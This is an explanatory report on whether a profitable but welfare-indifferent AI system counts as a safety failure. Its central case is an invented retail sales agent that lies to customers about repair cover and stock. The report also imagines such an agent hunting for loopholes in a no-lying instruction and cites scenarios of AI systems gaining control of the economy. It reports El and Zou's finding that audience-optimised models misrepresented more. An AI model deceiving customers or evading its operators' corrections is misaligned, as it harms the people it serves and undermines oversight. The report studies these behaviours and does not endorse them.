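# Is a profitable AI system that is indifferent to human welfare a safety failure?

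## The question and the terms it depends on

An AI system can do what its owner wants, earn money, and give no weight to the welfare of the people it affects. Researchers in AI ethics and governance disagree about whether such a system is a safety failure, partly because they use "safety" to mean different things. They also disagree about how these systems behave, who ends up with the money they earn, and what people owe one another once machines can do much of the work.

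### An invented case

In this invented case, a chain of appliance shops buys an AI agent, a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little step-by-step direction, and puts it in charge of sales and customer support. The agent recommends products, offers discounts, sells repair plans and decides on refunds. The company rewards it only for the profit it brings in. Profit rises, and most customers get quick and competent service, but the agent falsely tells some of them that a repair plan covers certain faults or that a cheaper machine is out of stock. The managers never ordered this, but when the complaints reach them, they look at the profit and leave the reward unchanged. They then dismiss the 1,200 people who used to do the work.

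The case raises the question of whether this particular system has failed, and the separate question of whether AI that displaces people in general is acceptable, provided that they keep an income. If the agent had never misled anybody, there would be no complaint about the customers, but 1,200 people would still be out of work. If a generous state replaced every lost wage, some customers would still have paid for cover that does not exist. Different parties are also responsible for the two possible wrongs. The agent misled the customers, while the managers dismissed the staff and could have done so even if the agent had been more honest. The questions also differ in scale. Clerks from one chain can look for work at another, whereas the general question concerns an economy in which the other chains have bought the agent too.

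### Operator, alignment, externality

The *operator* of an AI system is the company or person who runs it and receives its earnings. Here the operator is the appliance chain, even if another firm built the underlying model. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the word for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, though they concede that different parties could fill these roles.

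*Intent alignment* means that the system tries to do what its operator wants. Paul Christiano gave this definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) and used the name in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns the system's motive, not its competence. An assistant who buys apples for an employer, thinking she wants them when she would rather have oranges, is still aligned. Christiano admits that words such as "motive" and "intention" are hard to apply to an AI system. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from the objective its developers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, for example, but it would be wrong to say that they are trying to maximise it. The reward for profit in the invented case is therefore a reason to suspect that the agent pursues only profit, but it does not prove it.

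Korinek and Balwit point out that a system can meet Christiano's definition even when its operator wants something that is bad for everyone else. They describe a wider standard, *social alignment*, under which a system's goals also take account of the welfare of everyone it affects. In two of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In the first, he is dismayed when he finds out. He specified the goal too narrowly, so the system has failed its own operator. In the second, he finds out and carries on, so the system is doing what he wants and the failure is a social one. The software could be identical in both examples, and only Mark's attitude needs to differ. The appliance managers resemble Mark in the second example. If the complaints had horrified them, the agent would have been faulty by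 their own standards, and they would have had every reason to fix it.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, as when smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' washing. Korinek and Balwit use a broader definition, which covers any case in which an AI system affects others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. The misled customers are parties to the sale, so their loss is an externality only under the broader definition, since nobody agrees to be deceived. The dismissed staff are not parties to any of the agent's sales. Korinek and Balwit count losses like theirs as externalities when AI removes jobs without generating enough new ones. They call these externalities pecuniary because the harm occurs through market prices, as lower demand for labour reduces wages.

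Neither reading implies that operators should drive every externality to zero. Korinek and Balwit think a system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs may well be worth having. They describe social alignment as requiring the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose. This is hard to achieve in practice because members of a society often disagree about the balance, and Korinek and Balwit accept that social preferences will provide no guidance on some choices.

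### Displacement, welfare, indifference

*Displacement* is AI taking over people's work and, in a wider sense, their part in running the economy and society. The 1,200 clerks illustrate the narrow sense. The wider sense would apply if the chain's buyers, planners and eventually its directors came to approve whatever the agent recommended because they could no longer judge its recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, expect agents to unsettle labour markets by doing cognitive tasks that used to need a person, such as analysing legal documents or writing software.

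*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Theories differ on what it consists of, and this matters in practice. Korinek and Balwit give the example of the instruction "make us happy," which could refer to pleasant experience, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, or something else. If welfare is pleasant experience, a dismissed clerk who receives her old wage for life may be better off than before, because she has more free time. If it includes doing something that other people need, she has lost a part of it that the money does not replace.

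*Indifference* here means giving no weight to people's welfare except where it affects the goal pursued. An indifferent sales agent refunds customers who are likely to buy again and stalls the rest. A hostile agent would treat the customer's loss as a goal in itself and give up some profit to cause it. An agent making an ordinary error differs from both. It quotes last year's refund period because nobody updated the file, and it gives the right one as soon as somebody does, even where that loses a sale.

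The exception in the definition means that an indifferent agent will treat people well most of the time, because satisfied customers come back. Good service is therefore weak evidence that the agent gives their welfare any weight. Indifference makes a difference only where the customer's interest and the operator's profit diverge.

Moral philosophy has an older version of the distinction. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson imagines someone treading on his hand. The pain may be just as sharp whether the person did it by accident while trying to help, in contemptuous disregard of his existence, or out of a wish to injure him, but Strawson would resent the disregard and the malice in a way he would not resent the accident. On his account, people demand some goodwill from those they deal with and are offended by its absence, even when there is no ill will.

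Strawson's example is about human beings, and only part of it applies to software. He also describes an "objective attitude", in which people see someone as a case for management or treatment and so do not resent them. That may be the fitting attitude to a piece of software. If so, the customers should direct their resentment at the managers, who read the complaints. The example still shows that the size of an injury doesn't settle what lay behind it, and that people have reason to care about both.

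### Why nobody minds an indifferent thermostat

A thermostat gives no weight to anyone's welfare either. It compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which sorts systems by the kind of agency they have, places the thermostat below the minimum for agency because comparing two values involves no weighing of what matters in the situation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives a similar reason, that the thermostat only reacts and cannot evaluate alternatives.

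The thermostat's weakness only partly explains why it is harmless. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents on autonomy, generality, the complexity of their goals, and efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change with how consequential its surroundings are. They offer a rough scale for efficacy that gives the same rank to slight control over a physical environment and moderate control exercised through human intermediaries. A thermostat heats a physical room without a human intermediary, so it could rank as high on that scale as an agent that affects the world by talking to shoppers.

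A capable sales agent has more complex goals than a thermostat. A thermostat has one goal and one direct way to reach it, while the agent breaks "more profit" into smaller aims and chooses among many ways to pursue each. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists four marks of growing agency, and the hypothetical sales agent has all of them. Its managers specified the goal but not the method, it deals with customers directly rather than through a clerk, it works towards a measurable objective, and it can plan ahead, for example by giving a discount today to win a sale next month.

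Indifference starts to matter when a system chooses how to pursue its goal. Some ways of raising profit depend on a customer believing something false. A system that gives no weight to welfare has no reason to avoid these methods when they are profitable, unless its operator has ruled them out beforehand. A heating engineer can foresee nearly everything a thermostat will do, but a shop's managers cannot list in advance every falsehood that might sell a dishwasher.

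Writers on AI risk have applied the same reasoning to much more powerful systems. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* considers whether an AI that is indifferent to humanity might leave it alone. It answers that living things contain energy the system could use for its own ends, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". The argument applies only to a machine that can take what it wants from everyone, which the appliance chain's agent cannot do. But in both cases, the harm comes from people having something the goal requires.

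### Three camps

People who work on AI would disagree about the invented case. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, describes three camps. Researchers in AI ethics study harms from present-day systems, including bias, disinformation, loss of privacy and energy use. Researchers in AI safety, the camp in which Häggström places most of his own work, study the possible consequences, including human extinction, of AI capable enough to rival humanity for control. Accelerationists want development to go faster. Those Häggström names, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, fear that excessive caution will slow or halt progress that would benefit people. Other accelerationists do not argue from human benefit at all.

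An ethics researcher would probably call the retailer's agent a failure already, because it deceived customers. A safety researcher might reply that the managers can switch it off whenever they like, and worry about the same indifference in a system they could not switch off. Many accelerationists would see the 1,200 dismissals as a normal downside of getting richer. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety research treats alignment as a problem of control, while ethics research treats it as a problem of justice. The invented agent is under control but treats some of its customers unjustly, so it is a failure of justice but not of control.

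The camps can also be divided by time horizon. In *PRISM* (2025), accelerationists and those who fear extinction both reason from distant outcomes, while a third group starts from present injustices. Häggström thinks the labels "near-term" and "long-term" have become misleading, because many leading experts believe the critical breakthrough may come within this decade. He would like ethics and safety researchers to work together against the accelerationists.

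So far the two fields mostly ignore each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from both fields, up to July 2025, and classed 95.4% of those they could score as disengaged from the other field. A language model did the scoring, and a paper that never mentions the other field counts as disengaged, so the figure reflects lack of mention more than hostility. That is still a problem for a case like the retailer's, which needs the tools of both fields.

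### The order of the judgement

To judge the retailer, or displacement at large, we first have to define a safety failure, because the later answers depend on that definition. If "safety" covers only whether the operator keeps control, the agent passes, and no evidence about customers could change that. After that, someone has to show that the agent is indifferent and has not simply made mistakes.

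Only then can we count gains and losses and see whether the people who lose are also the people who gain. The next question is whether the gains will last. For example, dismissed staff who live on a share of the profits would lose that income if whoever holds the profits decided to stop paying them.

This counting assumes that losses to human beings matter enough to outweigh whatever a faster or more intelligent successor might achieve. Some people deny this. The report takes up their challenge to human priority after the count, when it is clear what people would lose if the challenge were accepted. Consent is a further question, since people may be entitled to refuse even an arrangement that would benefit them. The report turns to the law last. A practice can be legal and still be a failure, and courts and regulators can add to the earlier answers by deciding who must stop and who must pay.

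## What counts as a safety failure under each definition

The appliance chain's agent is probably safe by the definition engineers use. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes this definition from safety science, the discipline behind risk assessment in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Industrial standards use the same idea, including IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

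Engineers can rarely remove risk altogether, so someone has to judge how much is acceptable. That judgment varies with the industry and the setting in which a system operates. For a sales agent, it depends on what the agent sells and what it lies about. A customer loses some money if the agent falsely claims that a repair plan covers a worn door seal, but she could die if it falsely claims that a recalled gas cooker is safe to use. Any safety engineer would call an agent that made the second claim unsafe.

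The lies in the invented case, which concern repair cover and stock, don't fit the definition well. Fearnley and Habli's examples of property are infrastructure, critical resources and equipment, and a customer who overpaid for repair cover still has a working dishwasher, though one could argue that lost money is damage to property. The dismissals don't fit well either. Health has traditionally included severe psychological injury, such as trauma, so a clerk who broke down after losing her job might count, but one who felt bored and a little lost on full pay would not.

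The engineering definition covers risk as well as harm that has already happened. An agent that has never misled anybody may still be unsafe if it is likely enough to mislead someone about something dangerous. Indifference to customers' welfare makes that more likely, so it is a hazard, but it becomes a safety failure only when the resulting risk is unacceptable.

### How "safety" came to cover more

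Fearnley and Habli argue that AI has stretched this definition in two directions. They call this "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam used for the way ideas about harm widen over time. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The word later widened in kind, to cover adults at work and people online, and in severity, to cover milder acts, including unintentional ones.

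"Safety" now covers more kinds of harm than it once did, including systemic injustices, such as biased hiring, and the possible extinction of humanity. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain listed disruption to labour markets among the societal harms to consider when assessing AI. The word also covers milder harms than before, so some researchers now test whether chatbots damage users' mood and emotional wellbeing. The dismissal of the 1,200 clerks is a safety matter if the word covers these additional kinds of harm, but a clerk's low spirits on full pay are one only if it covers milder harms too.

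Standards bodies have begun to use the broader categories. In 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a framework for managing AI risk. According to *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, the proposal distinguished harm to individuals from harm to society and from harm to a system such as global finance or a supply chain. An assessor could record mass dismissals under these categories, but they don't specify how many dismissals would be unacceptable.

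Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the wider usage. Assessors who look at several kinds of harm together can notice how one makes another worse. Developers also have to be clearer about what they are promising. In industries such as energy and transport, they write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They could leave the harm unnamed when everyone took "safe" to refer to physical injury, but now they have to specify it. The appliance chain, for instance, would have to say whether its claim that the agent is safe covers being cheated.

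Defining safety broadly causes confusion and quarrels within the field. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared the broad usage to making the US agency for workplace safety responsible for retraining laid-off workers. Another danger is "safetywashing", where a company presents a general improvement in its model as an advance in safety.

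Albergotti's comparison is a good argument for leaving the dismissed clerks out of the definition of safety. Countries already have employment ministries and benefit offices, and a safety inspector has no particular skill in their work. Consumer protection bodies could likewise deal with the misled customers. But the argument works only where those bodies exist and can cope with an agent that talks to thousands of shoppers a day. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether widening the definition is progress. They warn that a definition covering everything becomes useless in practice, and that the traditional one may miss much of the damage AI does.

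### Harm as the test

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a wide definition. On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare this with two narrower views, the "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field to catastrophic risks, mainly from future systems, and the "Engineering Conception", which limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

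They judge each definition by how well it explains what holds the field together and how well it helps to reduce harm. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception explains the field poorly, because most technical safety research studies existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what was in its training data. The Engineering Conception would exclude central questions, such as whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, because engineering methods are poorly suited to answering them.

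For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second does the same but considers only catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would prevent more harm than the others. They respond to the worry that research on catastrophes would suffer by arguing that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work.

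The reply is fair, but the comparison is true almost by definition, because a community that could accurately rank every project by the harm it prevents would do best at preventing harm. Actual funders have to guess, and a narrower remit might keep them from spreading their money too thinly. The argument about what unites the field seems stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to forecast.

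Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research, so judging a single system requires a further step. The natural step is to count a system as a failure when it causes, or is likely to cause, the harms that the field tries to prevent. A field can aim to reduce all harm, but judging one product requires a threshold, because otherwise every car and kitchen knife would count as a failure. The engineers' idea of unacceptable risk can provide that threshold.

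Under that threshold, misleading the customers is clearly a safety failure. The agent repeatedly lied to them, they lost money as a result, and the chain could have prevented it. The effect on staff is harder to judge. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explicitly include economic harms, which one taxonomy they cite describes as automation making existing inequalities worse. A clerk who keeps her full wage has lost no income, so whether she has been harmed depends on whether her welfare includes doing work that somebody needs. The Safety Conception does not settle this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that safety researchers assume the outcomes they try to prevent are harmful and measurable.

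They also place most questions about power and legitimacy outside AI safety, because people do not naturally describe these questions in terms of harm. The clerks might object that nobody consulted them, or that a few owners now decide how everyone else lives. Under the Safety Conception, those complaints could be justified without being about safety.

### What the operator wants

Intent alignment concerns only what the operator wants, so it leaves out the customers. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano says the problem is to get an AI system to try to do the right thing, and that working out what the right thing is is a separate problem. The chain wanted profit and got it, and its managers left the reward unchanged after learning how the agent made the money. As far as anyone outside can tell, the agent is not a safety failure under this definition.

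The agent might still be misaligned, because an agent can please its operator without trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose the managers changed their minds and told the agent to stop lying, even if profits fell. An aligned agent would stop, but one that pursued only profit might look for misleading statements that the instruction didn't quite forbid. The managers in the invented case never give such an instruction, so their satisfaction doesn't show which kind of agent they have.

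Dismissing the staff is not a failure of intent alignment either. The managers wanted to do it, and they did it themselves.

People often use "alignment" more loosely than this. In his AXRP interview, Christiano defines it as a system trying to do what "you" or "we" want. His standard bad case is a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing, so there the system is meant to serve all of humanity. Korinek and Balwit find the same ambiguity in other writers on alignment, who refer to "our" objectives or what "we" want without saying who is included. The chain could truthfully advertise an "aligned" agent, and shoppers could reasonably take that to mean it acts in their interest.

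Still, a good reason to keep the narrow definition is that society mostly controls machines by controlling the people who run them. Korinek and Balwit point out that this works only if the operators follow society's norms and the systems follow the operators. A regulator's order to end the deception would be worthless if the agent ignored the chain's managers. Intent alignment therefore helps protect the customers, but not from managers who don't mind deceiving them.

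Where either condition fails, Korinek and Balwit favour applying norms to AI systems directly. A rule forbidding sales agents to misstate what a plan covers would bind this agent whatever its managers thought. They note that such rules can even make enforcement easier. For example, it is easier to test an algorithm for bias than to show that an individual loan officer was biased.

### What society would choose

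Korinek and Balwit make their wider standard, social alignment, more precise with a *partial ordering*, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Society may agree that option A is better than both B and C but have no agreed view on whether B is better than C. A system violates social alignment if it makes a choice that society generally agrees should have been different. It cannot violate social alignment by choosing between options on which society has no agreed view.

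Misleading the customers is clearly a violation. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a system that manipulates consumers into buying on false pretences, and very few people would defend that. But not every harm counts as a failure under their definition. If the agent won customers from a rival chain by giving better advice, the rival would lose money, but most societies accept that kind of loss as part of competition.

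People are much less likely to agree on what to do about the staff. Suppose three voters consider three policies: keeping the clerks in their jobs, dismissing them on full pay, and retraining them for other work.

- Voter 1 prefers keeping to paying, and paying to retraining.
- Voter 2 prefers paying to retraining, and retraining to keeping.
- Voter 3 prefers retraining to keeping, and keeping to paying.

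Keeping beats paying by two votes to one, with voters 1 and 3 in favour. Paying beats retraining, and retraining beats keeping, by the same margin. Each policy loses to another, so majority voting produces no best option, even though every voter's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under some reasonable conditions, no method of combining individual rankings can always avoid such problems unless one person dictates the result.

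Economists sometimes avoid this problem by assuming a *social welfare function*, a formula that gives each outcome a single score. The choice of formula can decide whether a change counts as an improvement. Suppose the dismissals cost each of the 1,200 clerks $6,000 a year, or $7.2 million in total, and bring everyone else a combined $17 million. Under a function that adds up income, the change is an improvement, because the total rises by $9.8 million. Under a Rawlsian function, which counts only the income of the worst-off person, the change is a loss if the clerks were already the worst off. If the dismissed clerks keep their full wages, neither function shows a loss, because both measure only income.

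It also matters who pays the clerks, because a loss is not an externality in Korinek and Balwit's sense if the beneficiary compensates for it. If the chain pays the clerks' wages out of its new profits, it has covered their financial loss. If the state pays them the same amount, the chain is still imposing an externality, because it has passed its costs to taxpayers, who did not agree to the dismissals either.

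Korinek and Balwit think nearly everyone would agree that it is undesirable to build a superhuman AI that displaces all human labour without making sure that people have enough to live on. They don't claim such agreement for cases where displaced people do have enough to live on, so it is unclear whether those cases would be failures of social alignment.

### Four parties with claims on the system

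Gabriel and Keeling, in their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), think that alignment involves four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system is misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours one of them at another's expense. They list six ways for this to happen:

- favouring the AI system over the user
- favouring the AI system over society
- favouring the user over society
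- favouring the developer over the user
- favouring the developer over society
- favouring society over the user, for example by restricting freedom too much for the sake of national security.

They add two cases in which a system does harm and nobody gains. It may harm its user, as when it breaks, or it may harm society.

The scheme has no separate role for an operator that buys its AI from someone else, so the chain could count as either the developer or the user, and the agent fails in both cases. If the chain counts as the developer, its customers are the users, and the lies favour the developer over the user. Gabriel and Keeling give manipulating users to serve the developer's goals as an example of this failure. If the chain counts as the user, its customers belong to society, and the lies favour the user over society.

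Profit doesn't count in favour of an AI system's alignment. An assistant that makes a great deal of money can be misaligned if the money comes from treating users badly. Gabriel and Keeling describe the opposite case, in which strong privacy protections please users but deprive the developer of valuable data. Such a system might fail commercially and still be aligned.

For the staff, the question is whether the arrangement favours the chain disproportionately. Full pay is evidence that it does not. But Gabriel and Keeling think proportionality should depend on principles that people have endorsed through a fair process, not only on adding up gains and losses. They also think some claims are rights, which a large enough benefit to somebody else does not simply outweigh. A society might decide that workers are owed only an income, or also a say before a company automates their jobs. Until it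 decides, Gabriel and Keeling's account does not settle whether the arrangement is disproportionate.

This is a weakness for anyone who wants an answer today, and Gabriel and Keeling accept that people will often have to rely on an intuitive sense of proportion. That is enough in the customers' case, since hardly anyone thinks a bigger profit justifies selling cover that doesn't exist.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also treats alignment as a relationship with several parties. It uses the economists' model of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Problems can arise because the agent has the wrong objective or has information that its principals lack. The sales agent may have both defects, since it pursues only profit and has more information about the repair plan's terms than the shopper does.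 Correcting its objective would not remove the information gap, so customers would still need a way to check what it tells them.

### Whose failure it is

These definitions can identify a failure without showing who is responsible for it. People who write about AI disasters often sort them into misuse, where a person wanted the bad outcome; misalignment, where the AI system pursued it against its creators' wishes; and accidents, where an error caused it and nobody in charge wanted it.

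Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, gives an example that fits none of these definitions on its own. Bob is considering an AI system that plans business strategy. His firm will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle otherwise. He suspects that if enough people buy such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway, much as firms buy petrol vans while believing in climate change. Eventually the systems use all the resources in the universe to keep many twenty-first-century businesses thriving, and nothing of human value is left.

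This looks like misuse because Bob chose it knowingly, although he wanted a successful firm and did not want to ruin the future. It also looks like misalignment because the strange values that prevail belong to the AI systems, but those systems gained influence only because people like Bob bought them. To the technology's makers or to legislators, it looks like an accident, since they may never have meant to leave such a decision to Bob. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both Bob's choice and the systems' values, and that an economy can naturally produce such combinations.

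One reply is that an "accident" is any bad result the operator did not want, so misalignment is one kind of accident and the categories were never meant to be exclusive. This clarifies how the terms relate, but it doesn't settle how to classify Bob's case, because he foresaw the result and accepted it.

The appliance managers are in a similar position on a much smaller scale. They did not set out to cheat anyone, but they accepted the cheating once they knew about it. *TASRA* sorts risks by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. One type, "willful indifference", covers cases like this, in which creators are unconcerned about the moral consequences of their technology.

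Critch and Russell give the example of an invented company called X-corp. X-corp uses automated testing to attract more users, and its system learns to make users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's products can solve. Some employees complain, but there is never a convenient time to change such a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit. The auditors cannot understand the system, no regulation requires X-corp to make it understandable, and they find no fault. X-corp keeps growing and harming its users.

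This category refers to indifference among the people in charge. Their system may also be indifferent, but the label would fit even if the system had no goals. The appliance managers have less excuse than X-corp's managers because they have customers' complaints and don't need an auditor to find the problem. Before the complaints, their case would have fit another of the taxonomy's types, "worse than expected", which covers well-intended technology that turns out badly.

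David Krueger, an AI researcher, makes a related complaint in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk). He thinks "accident" excuses developers by implying that nobody could have foreseen the harm, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended it. He thinks most of the danger is "structural", as with climate change. Somewhat selfish people accept a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, and he expects them to deploy AI recklessly unless they are regulated.

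Several readers defended the word "accident". Investigators called Three Mile Island an accident and still assigned plenty of blame, and people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. One reader thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it implies that no particular person or company did wrong. These readers may be right about ordinary usage. Krueger's better point is that a known side effect is not an accident, which applies to the managers from the day they read the complaints.

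In 2025, Google DeepMind set out four risk areas, which divide the ground differently:

- *Misuse*: a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- *Mistakes*: the system causes harm without realising it.
- *Structural risks*: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

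If another firm built the model and did not intend it to cheat shoppers, the lies are misalignment, provided that the agent knew they were harmful. An agent can therefore be misaligned with its developer while doing what its operator wants. If the chain built the agent itself, the lies are harder to classify. They are not misuse, because nobody instructed the agent to cause harm. Calling them misalignment is strained, because the agent is not acting against its developer's wishes once the developer has decided to tolerate the lies. The agent knew what it was doing, so it made no mistake, and the managers could have stopped it by changing the reward, so the problem is not structural. A company that builds its own profitable system and doesn't mind the damage fits none of the four areas well, and "willful indifference" describes the case much better.

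Displacement of staff fits DeepMind's structural risk area more easily, at least when it happens across the whole economy. DeepMind's examples of structural risk include AI taking over more and more human work and so weakening people's sense of achievement. DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and thinks structural risks call for a broader response from society than developers can provide. In *TASRA*, displacement on that scale would come under "diffusion of responsibility", its category for harms that no single institution is mainly responsible for creating. In one of its stories, most of the displaced workers receive generous severance pay, and the danger comes later, when people can no longer stop the automated companies.

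### The verdicts compared

The table shows whether the invented case is a safety failure under each definition, assuming the dismissed staff keep their full pay. It includes the Catastrophic Conception because many safety researchers use "safety" that way.

| Definition | A system fails when | Misled customers | Displaced but paid staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety science | it poses an unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment | No failure, unless a lie conceals a danger | No failure, unless someone suffers severe psychological injury |
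| Catastrophic harm only | it threatens a catastrophe | No failure | No failure at one chain; unclear if AI displaces nearly everyone |
| Any unacceptable harm | it causes or risks such harm, including economic harm | Failure | Depends on whether losing work harms a person who keeps the income |
| Intent alignment | it is not trying to do what its operator wants | No visible failure, because the managers accept the lies | No failure |
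| Social alignment | it makes choices that society generally agrees are wrong | Failure | No clear verdict, because society disagrees |
| Four-party account | it disproportionately favours one party over another | Failure | Depends on principles chosen through a fair process |

Whether the harm to customers is a safety failure depends on whether "safety" covers fairly small financial losses to people other than the operator. If it does, the agent has failed under any of the three wider definitions. Otherwise, the agent counts as safe even though the chain used it to cheat its customers.

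The narrow definitions have practical advantages. Engineers know how to test for physical danger and have standards to test against. Intent alignment is a technical problem that someone has to solve before any instruction to behave better can work. Restricting "safety" to catastrophe keeps attention on irreversible outcomes. A company that calls its agent safe in one of these senses may be telling the truth, as long as it says which sense it means.

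Intent alignment and the engineering definition are poorly suited to deciding whether indifference to human welfare is a safety failure. Under intent alignment, what happens to customers affects the verdict only if the operator cares about it. The engineering definition covers only some of the ways a profit-seeking system can hurt people. A wider definition is better for this question, with a threshold to exclude trivial harms. The four-party account also identifies who gained at whose expense, which the idea of harm alone does not.

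Even a wide definition leaves open whether the paid staff's case is a safety failure. People who accept the harm-based definition can disagree about whether a clerk on full pay has lost anything that matters, and people who accept the four-party account can disagree about what the chain owes her. The customers' case raises fewer philosophical questions, but judging it takes more evidence about why the agent misled them.

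## How to tell whether a profitable system is indifferent to people

An indifferent agent would serve customers well whenever that paid, so the quick and competent service that most of the appliance chain's customers got doesn't show that its agent cares about them. A profitable year may be evidence of how much customers gained, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would treat a customer it could make money by cheating.

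### Putting profit and welfare in conflict

Suppose the agent earns $40 on average from an honest sales pitch and $55 from one that falsely says a repair plan covers a certain fault. Let H be the customer's loss from the falsehood, and let w be the weight the agent gives to a dollar of her loss compared with a dollar of profit. An agent that weighs one against the other will lie when

15 > w × H.

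An agent with w = 0.5 stops lying once the customer would lose more than $30. An indifferent agent has w = 0, so it lies no matter how much she would lose.

The informative test therefore keeps the $15 gain fixed and varies the harm. In one version, the customer wastes $20 on cover she doesn't need. In the other, she faces a $1,500 repair bill that she thought the plan would pay. The chance of a complaint or lawsuit has to be the same in both, because otherwise an agent that cared only about profit would also lie less as the harm grew. If the agent lies equally often in both versions, the size of the customer's loss makes no difference to it. The test gives only an upper limit on the weight the agent gives to her welfare. An agent that still lies when she will lose $1,500 might give it some weight, but that weight must be below 0.01.

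The tester also needs to rule out error, by asking the agent what the plan covers when no sale is involved. If it gets the answer wrong there too, it is misinformed. Another version of the test should use a falsehood that harms nobody. An agent that refuses to tell even that one is following a rule against lying. The rule protects customers, but it isn't evidence that the agent gives their welfare any weight, and the same agent might stall their refunds, which requires no lie.

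The main experiments so far measure how often a system misbehaves when misbehaviour is profitable, which is easier than measuring whether it is indifferent to people. They are still useful as long as we keep track of where the indifference comes from.

Indifference can come from the training objective, when a developer rewards a system for sales and it learns whatever sells. It can also come from the operator's instruction, when the operator tells a system that could behave better to consider only profit, or from neglect, when nobody wanted the harm but nobody checked for it. Changing the instruction helps distinguish the first two. If the misconduct stops when the operator asks for honesty, the old instruction was probably responsible, and if it continues, training is the likelier source. Neglect is easier to find in a company's records than in its software, because the records can show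 what the company measured before release and what it did when it learned of the harm.

### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to succeed with an audience. In the sales task, a model wrote pairs of pitches for 1,024 electronic products from their Amazon descriptions. Twenty simulated customers, each with a different personality and all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

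They repeated the procedure with campaign statements for political candidates and with social media posts about news stories. They then had the trained models compete with the untrained ones on new material, and used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check the output for misconduct, such as claims that the product description didn't support. Human evaluators checked the accuracy of GPT-4o's judgments.

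These are the results for text feedback. An untrained model competing with itself would win 50% of the time.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misconduct measured | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
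| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts, and both rose. Across the two models and five kinds of misconduct, the rate rose in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, the untrained model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material, while the trained one said it was silicone, although the description did not mention silicone.

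The best-known figures from the experiment are relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute ones. El and Zou report a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. That is few for one shop but thousands for a company that writes millions of pitches. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, and the method that raised deceptive marketing by 14.0% raised sales by 5.9 points. The election summary similarly combines results from two models, with the gain in votes from Llama and the rise in misconduct from Qwen.

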